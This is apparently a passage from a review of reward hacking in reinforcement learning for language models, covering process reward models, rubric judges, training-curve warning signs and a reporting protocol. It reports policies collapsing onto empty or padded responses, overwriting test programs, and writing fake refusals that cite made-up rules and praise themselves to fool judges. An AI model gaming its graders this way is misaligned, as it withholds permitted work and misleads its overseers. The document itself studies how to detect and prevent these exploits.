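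Adding a rule-based reward on 10% of the problems did not reliably help. In one comparison using the supervised PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exploitation began earlier with the added reward. Cheng and colleagues had found the same addition useful, and it produced their best model. On average, though, a policy that solves 70% of its problems gains only 0.07 per response from the rule-based reward, whereas an empty response earned 0.65 from the supervised PRM.

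PRM rewards can still be worth using. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three mathematics benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43.2% after training with rule-based rewards. With the supervised PRM, it reached 45.8% at the last checkpoints before it began exploiting the PRM, so a team that stopped training there would have reported an improvement over rule-based rewards.

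### Letting the answer check overrule the step scores

Agrawal and colleagues tested a stricter way of combining the two rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with several rewards, including Math-Verify's rules alone and the product of the PRM's step scores alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 71.11 | 39.80 |
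| Product of step scores | 31.16 | 14.20 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 71.00 | 39.60 |
| VeriGate without its gate | 67.70 | 34.00 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 |

The first two rows compare separately trained policies, so they don't show a fall within one run. A 7-billion-parameter policy was hardly affected, scoring 92.33 on GSM8K when trained with rules and 92.00 when trained with step scores. Its training also updated only a small set of added weights and allowed responses four times as long, so its larger size may not be the reason.

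The gate uses the rules when they accept some responses in a group and reject others, and uses the PRM only when the rules reject all eight. A wrong response with excellent step scores can therefore never beat a correct one to the same problem. The PRM still has plenty of influence, since before training the 1.5B policy got all eight answers wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

An exploit should spread most easily on those problems, yet the gate prevented the collapse. Rewards for correct answers on the other problems probably kept the policy solving problems. But the PRM reward did not always fail without a gate. In a separate experiment on 2,969 of these hard problems, the policy trained on step scores alone reached 64.52 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 for the one trained with rules. The collapse on the full dataset may therefore depend on the training mix or on chance.

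VeriGate also changes how the PRM's scores are used. It gives each step the total score from that point onward, then compares this with the average for the group:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick leaves the advantages unchanged if it raises all the totals by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. This result doesn't apply while only some responses use the trick, which is when GRPO makes it spread.

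Scoring the responses with a second PRM helped expose the exploitation. On the hard problems, responses from the policy trained on step scores averaged 0.508 under the PRM used in training but only 0.033 under an independent one, Math-Shepherd. Responses from VeriGate's policy averaged 0.201 under the training PRM and 0.142 under Math-Shepherd. But both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score does not show that its policy gave more correct answers.

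### How a weak rubric judge goes wrong

Rubric judges are used mostly where rules cannot determine whether an answer passes. Wang and colleagues planted biases in such a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that judges make on their own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepted.

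The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but their grades did not affect training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. They then measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

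| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with reference panel before training (%) | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The reference panel scored them higher than the smaller policy, but a similar share of their new credits was wrong.

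The rise may partly reflect slower progress rather than exploitation. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 100 new criteria at every check by chance. If the policy also makes 156 real improvements, 39% of the new credits are wrong. If it later makes only 54, the share is 65%, even though the policy has not learned to exploit the judge. Chance errors alone probably don't explain the rise, though, because the weak judge's reward kept increasing after the panel's had levelled off.

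Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, diverged in the same way. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The policy trained with the weak judge therefore lost some of its improvement but still ended above its starting score. Each setting had only one run.

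Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36.0% went to responses that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. Another 34.6% were for content that the response had implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic, or named a related idea, but didn't make the required point. These categories are approximate because language models produced them from the judges' explanations.

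### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits part of what makes a response good. To test for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare responses from the policy trained with the strong medical judge to responses from the original model. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

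The trained policy's responses had become nearly three times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reference models' average rating rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness. The rubrics explain much of this, because they gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other faults. Adding a doubtful claim might satisfy another criterion and rarely lowered the score.

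The 78.4% figure partly reflects the instructions for the comparison without rubrics. They told the reference models to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Someone who cared more about coverage might have preferred the trained policy more often. The preference for the original policy was also weaker on HealthBench questions, at 57% of untied cases. Still, the same models favoured different responses depending on whether they used the rubric, so errors in applying it cannot be the whole problem.

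Arunkumar and colleagues saw similar padding with their recall-only checker, whose score reached 0.974 while the true score fell. The same incentive appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model learning to match human critiques wrote far too many when the reward was recall. Even when the reward also counted precision, the model later began repeating identical critiques.

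### A policy that fooled the independent judge

An independent judge can reveal exploitation only if the trick doesn't also work on that judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the trick worked on both judges. The tasks were general instructions, such as requests for essays, and the judge gave each response a single score from 0 to 9. The "gold" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the data for training smaller Qwen3 judges and later scored the policies trained against them.

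Scores from judges that did not reason before scoring rose to the maximum, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it when given rubrics written by the gold judge.

With judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found the same strategy in all of them, although the graph alone looks like success. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy produced a refusal that cited supposed platform rules against writing text. The output then included a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praise for the refusal and a made-up rule banning exactly what the user had asked for.

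The trick still worked on the gold judge after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of user requests, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The trick worked less well there for policies that started from two Qwen models.

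The reasoning judges probably shared the gold judge's weaknesses because they had learned to imitate its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge without that imitation, its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses barely changed, from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies trained against it no longer scored well with the gold judge. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed even more closely, at 89.7, and its policies also failed with the gold judge. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore did not predict whether a trick that fooled the training judge would also fool the gold judge.

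Self-praise has appeared in other training runs with open-ended judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports it in a model that learned to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions. The developers based part of the reward on a rule-based verifier, which self-praise cannot influence.

### Which lessons apply to answer checkers

The exploited gold judge is the most direct warning for answer checking, because Huang and colleagues and Su and colleagues each used one model both to label a verifier's training data and to score the trained policies. But in answer checking, unlike essay grading, researchers can guard against this by using rules to grade held-out problems with plain numerical answers.

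The remedy for empty responses depends on the type of checker. Accepting "Thought process:" as a correct answer is an error that training the answer checker on more examples can fix. A PRM that approves a harmless opening sentence may be scoring that step correctly, so the reward also has to require a finished answer.

VeriGate's gate is useful only where rules can recognize correct answers, and many developers use model-based answer checkers because rules can't do this. If the rules rejected every correct response in a group, the gate would send that problem to the PRM.

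Omissions in a rubric matter little when the answer is a number or a formula, because the reference contains everything the answer must include. They matter more when the reference is a long explanation, as in Su and colleagues' school mathematics questions. A judge could easily accept a response that covers only part of the explanation, just as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges accepted criteria that were only partly met.

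## How exploitation shows in training curves

The training reward usually rises whether a policy is learning to solve problems or learning to fool its checker. Researchers plot the oracle reward alongside the training reward to tell which is happening. The two curves have shown several patterns, some of which are easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

### Shapes of the curves

In healthy training, the training reward and the oracle reward rise together. In the xVerify run by Huang and colleagues, they stayed within 0.004 of each other for 550 steps. A training reward that climbs away from the oracle reward is worrying, but the two can also lie far apart without any exploitation. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one security rule from their checker, the training reward ended 0.31 below the exact score in one run and 0.38 below it in another. The checker was too strict, but both policies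 still improved about as much as with exact rewards.

The easiest failure to see is a sudden jump in training reward. With Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the oracle reward agreed closely for hundreds of steps. Then the training reward surged, and later the oracle reward fell steeply. Hong and colleagues' frozen verifier produced a similar jump.

A slowly widening gap is harder to spot because the training reward doesn't show when it starts. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak rubric judge, its reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, while the reference panel's score levelled off midway through training. Gupta and Joshi cite logic-problem runs in which the curves began to diverge at about step 250.

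In a plateau, the oracle reward rises and then levels off too low. But a policy also levels off when it has learned all it can, so recognizing a plateau requires a second run with an exact checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* includes such runs. Without them, training with the "Certainly" flaw would have looked like a success, since accuracy rose from about 21% to 64%. The same comparison can be used to identify delayed training, where the oracle reward lags behind the run with the exact checker but ends at a similar level.

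When a checker is too easy to satisfy, the reward saturates almost immediately. Arunkumar and colleagues' decision-only checker gave nearly full marks within a few steps, and the reward curve then stayed flat. The policy can still get worse while the curve is flat. In one of the later repeats, the true score ended 0.094 below that of the exact-reward run, about the same gap as with a checker that rewarded padding.

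Gupta and Joshi also describe a rebound in policies that could overwrite the program testing their code. The policies' early attempts to cheat failed and they went back to honest work, but later attempts succeeded. A policy may therefore still learn to cheat after a gap has opened and closed.

### When exploitation began

The table lists the first reported step at which exploitation or its effects became visible, or the closest available figure.

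| Study | Verifier | Onset step | Visible sign | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B judge | Within one pass through 30,000 questions | Responses under 30 tokens; surge in divergence | Collapse onto "Thought Process:" |
| Huang and colleagues | Rules + fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | About 450, 400 and 200 on three datasets | Training reward leaves oracle reward | Collapse on DeepScaleR; weaker results on the other two |
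| Li, Wu and Liu | Qwen3-30B judge | About 150–170 in one run | Empty responses | 8 of 20 runs passed 200 false positives |
| Hong and colleagues | Frozen VerifyRM | About 120 | Reward jumps to nearly 1 | Accuracy far below the start |
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Weak checkers for image questions | About 150 | Science and mathematics reward stops growing | Sharp drop on related benchmarks |
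| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | Exact checker with planted flaws | About 50 for approximate answers | Nearly all wrong answers accepted | Plateau; collapse with "python" |
| Lyu and colleagues | Several judges, with triggers added to the policy | 40–60 in three runs | Wrong accepted responses spread | One trigger often replaced another |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Checker that ignores precision | Within the first 50 of 150 steps | More features cited | True score below the start |
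| Gadetsky and colleagues | Supervised process reward model | About 30 for Qwen2.5-7B | Empty responses | Collapse |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen process reward model | Within 100 | Reward reaches 1.0 | One opening sentence; no correct answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | Gradual; outside benchmark peaks at 200 | Panel score levels off | Part of the gain lost |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubric judge with planted biases | 68 to 478 | Favoured feature spreads in top responses | Lower scores than after clean training |
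| Liu and colleagues | Judges that reason first | About 700–1,000 | Training and gold scores both rise | Refusals that fool both judges |

A step covers a different amount of training in each study, so these numbers don't show which checkers fail fastest. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used 256, and Li, Wu and Liu used 16. By the onsets in the table, the policies had generated about 3.7 million responses on DeepScaleR, 12,800 on the arithmetic task and 2,400 in Li, Wu and Liu's run. Huang and colleagues also split each step's problems into smaller batches, apparently making four updates per step.

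The learning rate also affects the timing. In the simple equation for a trigger's growth, doubling the learning rate halves the time the trigger needs to reach a given share of responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* raised its learning rate gradually over the first 20 steps, so slow early updates took up a good part of the 50 steps before the approximate-answer checker accepted nearly everything. Training runs also differ in how heavily they penalize moving away from the starting model, and a large penalty can delay an exploit.

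The largest difference is probably how often the policy writes the trigger at the start of training. In the same equation, a trigger that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. Lyu and colleagues saw early onsets only after they had taught the policy to write triggers.

Researchers also define onset differently, and their choice of cut-offs can greatly change the measured onset when exploitation spreads gradually. Across the 12 combinations of cut-offs that Wang and colleagues tried, the onset for particular words in the medical task ranged only from step 91 to step 95, but the onset for the format bias ranged from step 301 to step 443.

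### Warning signs that are cheap to record

Training software can easily record response length, which collapsed in several of the worst failures but did not reveal padding. In Arunkumar and colleagues' two padded runs, the average explanation shrank from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58. In the healthy runs, which used exact rewards, it shrank even more, from 65 to 54 and from 67 to 50, so an alarm for falling length would have been more likely to go off in those runs. The number of cited features distinguished the padded runs from the others early on, but only someone who already suspected padding would think to count them.

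Other exploits make responses longer, such as the strings of random symbols that Huang and colleagues reported. Response length can also reveal failures other than exploitation. In Li, Wu and Liu's experiments, one policy stopped writing when trained with a repaired judge.

The share of responses that are identical across different problems might be a better measure of collapse onto a single phrase. This share should be close to zero when a policy writes real solutions, and it would have reached 94% for Zhao and colleagues' policy. It would not detect strings of random symbols, because each one can be different.

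KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply in Zhao and colleagues' run. Part of the reason may be the way software averages it. If the starting model writes a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ and the trained policy writes nothing else, the divergence for the whole response is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is 6.9. A healthy policy that has drifted by 0.01 per token has a larger total, 10, over a 1,000-token solution. Averaging per token makes the collapse easy to see, because the three-token trigger then scores 2.3 and the healthy policy 0.01.

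The same arithmetic shows that this measure would miss a change confined to the first word. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its solutions with "Certainly" and the trained policy opens all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 4.6, which over 300 tokens is only about 0.015 per token and looks like ordinary drift. Measuring divergence also requires a copy of the starting model, which a run without a KL penalty doesn't otherwise need.

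Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. It falls when the policy repeats one phrase, but also when the policy becomes more confident in correct solutions. It could rise when the policy produces random-looking text. Huang and colleagues' policy produced both lone symbols and long gibberish, so exploiting a single checker could move entropy in either direction. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

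The level of the training reward is also an ambiguous sign of exploitation. In Arunkumar and colleagues' run with a language model judge, the training reward reached 1.000, yet the policy was as good as those trained on exact rewards. Steps without a training signal are common in saturated runs, but they also occur when the task is easy. When the team trained on explanations of real public access policies, 85 of 150 steps had no signal even with the exact checker.

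### What held-out accuracy can hide

Accuracy on separate problems is a stronger test, provided that the training checker doesn't grade them. But it can keep rising long after exploitation begins, because real learning can outweigh the exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues took their first measurement, many of the weak medical judge's new credits were already wrong, yet the policy's score on HealthBench kept improving until step 200.

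The exploit may even raise a model's benchmark score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on unseen, real access policies. The padded model got the highest overall score of any model, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two trained on exact rewards. It cited nearly every feature, which happened to raise its overall score on these policies even though its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest.

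Average accuracy can also hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on their own majority answers instead of a trusted answer key. Across three models, they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. A reader who saw only Huang and colleagues' best scores on DeepScaleR would prefer the exploited verifier to the rule-based one. The paper prevents that mistake by showing reward curves and marking the exploited runs.

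### Scoring a sample with more trusted judges

Periodic oracle scoring is practical because it needs only a sample of responses. If Huang and colleagues scored 1,000 responses every 50 steps, they would add one oracle verdict for about every 410 training responses.

The sample is large enough to catch an exploit that has begun to spread. If a share $q$ of responses contains it, the chance that at least one appears among $n$ responses is

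$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one that uses the exploit if 0.1% of all responses use it, and an almost 100% chance if 1% do. But one wrong acceptance in 1,000 changes the average reward by only 0.001, which is less than the harmless gap in the xVerify run. To catch an exploit this early, someone has to read the responses on which the two judges disagree. The interval between checks also matters. In the worked example of a trigger's growth, the trigger went from 10% to 90% of responses in about 24 steps, so it could spread to most responses between two checks 50 steps apart.

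The oracle may share the training judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using a panel of models from three companies. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so their figures probably understate how often the training judge gave credit wrongly. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary responses, but the refusals that Liu and colleagues' policy learned to write show that the same trick can work on several judges.

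### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. It tests whether a policy already writes as it would if it could see the marking criteria.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes how probable each response is with the rubric and without it. The gap is

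$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses per prompt, and $o_{i,j}$ is response $j$ to prompt $i$. $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ are the response's average log-probability per token without and with the rubric. If these averages are −0.90 and −0.75, the gap is −0.15. On average the gap is zero or negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write the same way without the rubric as with it.

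In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then flattened or fell, while the training reward ended at or near its highest level. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so it can show that a run has gone on too long but can't precisely identify the best checkpoint.

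The method depends on the policy still writing good responses when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that this ability didn't decline in their runs, but it would disappear if the policy collapsed completely. A policy that writes "Thought Process:" with or without the rubric has a gap of zero, the best possible value. The measure may therefore suit gradual exploitation better than the sudden failures seen with answer checkers. It would also need changing for answer checking, because a policy that saw the reference answer in its instructions could copy it.

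### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches a training log for exploitation. For each response, it receives the training step, the prompt, the rubric and the total reward. It is not given separate values for the normal score and the planted bonus, or told which bias to look for. The agent compares early and late responses, identifies a possible shortcut, writes code to measure how common the shortcut is, and then narrows down when it began to spread.

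The agent flagged all six exploited runs. Its better version's onset estimates differed from the reference by 20 steps on average, or by about 8 excluding the gradual format run. An audit cost about five cents. General coding agents also found the exploitation in every run, but dated its onset less accurately. Two simpler monitors read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both missed the exploitation in all three medical runs, and showing one of them the rewards didn't help. A polite closing phrase looks suspicious only when it spreads through thousands of responses.

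The agent can date exploitation correctly and still misdiagnose it. One version dated the self-praise in the medical task to within a step but labelled it a formatting template. The agent also needs to inspect enough of the log. With a small search budget, it sometimes dated exploitation near the end of the run, when the shortcut had become obvious.

All six test runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had the complete log, including responses from long after the exploitation began. Finding the same pattern during training would be harder.

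### A proposed standard for reporting

In October 2026 Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for studies of this kind. Under the protocol, researchers should report the verifier's exact model and version, how the system extracts answers, how much of each response the verifier judges, and how long the verifier's output may be. They should also name the grader used for the final benchmarks, measure false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and report how often the verifier returns no valid verdict. Model-based verifiers should also be tested with adversarial responses.

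For training, researchers following the protocol should report an oracle reward alongside the training reward, results for the final checkpoint as well as the best, accuracy over several attempts as well as one, and results from several seeds or another measure of variation. For evaluation, they should test more than one model family, include runs with random rewards and format-only rewards, and use benchmarks newer than the model. They should also report results by problem and category, audit the reference answers, and publish their code and verdicts. If a policy first learns from another model's solutions, researchers should filter those solutions by true reward. If it trains on its own answers as labels, they should compare the resulting rewards with true rewards.

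Huang, Arunkumar, Mahmoud, Wang and their colleagues all recorded a more trusted score beside the training reward, as did *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Of these studies, the last meets the most other items. It tracks both kinds of error throughout training, uses two model families, repeats its main experiments with three seeds and reports accuracy over 16 attempts. Its simple task made much of this possible.

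The other studies meet fewer of these criteria. Arunkumar and colleagues report final scores and used models from two companies, but they ran several checkers only once. Huang and colleagues tested their verifiers thoroughly and describe their settings in detail, but they trained one policy model and their score tables give only the best checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both error rates on the starting policy's responses and tracked wrong credits during training, but they did one run per setting and used policies from one model family. Wang and colleagues published their code but worked mainly with one small policy. Zhao and colleagues tested their judge on many empty responses, but their graph of the collapsed run shows length and divergence, not an oracle reward.

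A study can follow the protocol completely without reporting the number of responses per step, the learning rate or the trigger's frequency before training. Readers need these figures to compare onset steps across studies.
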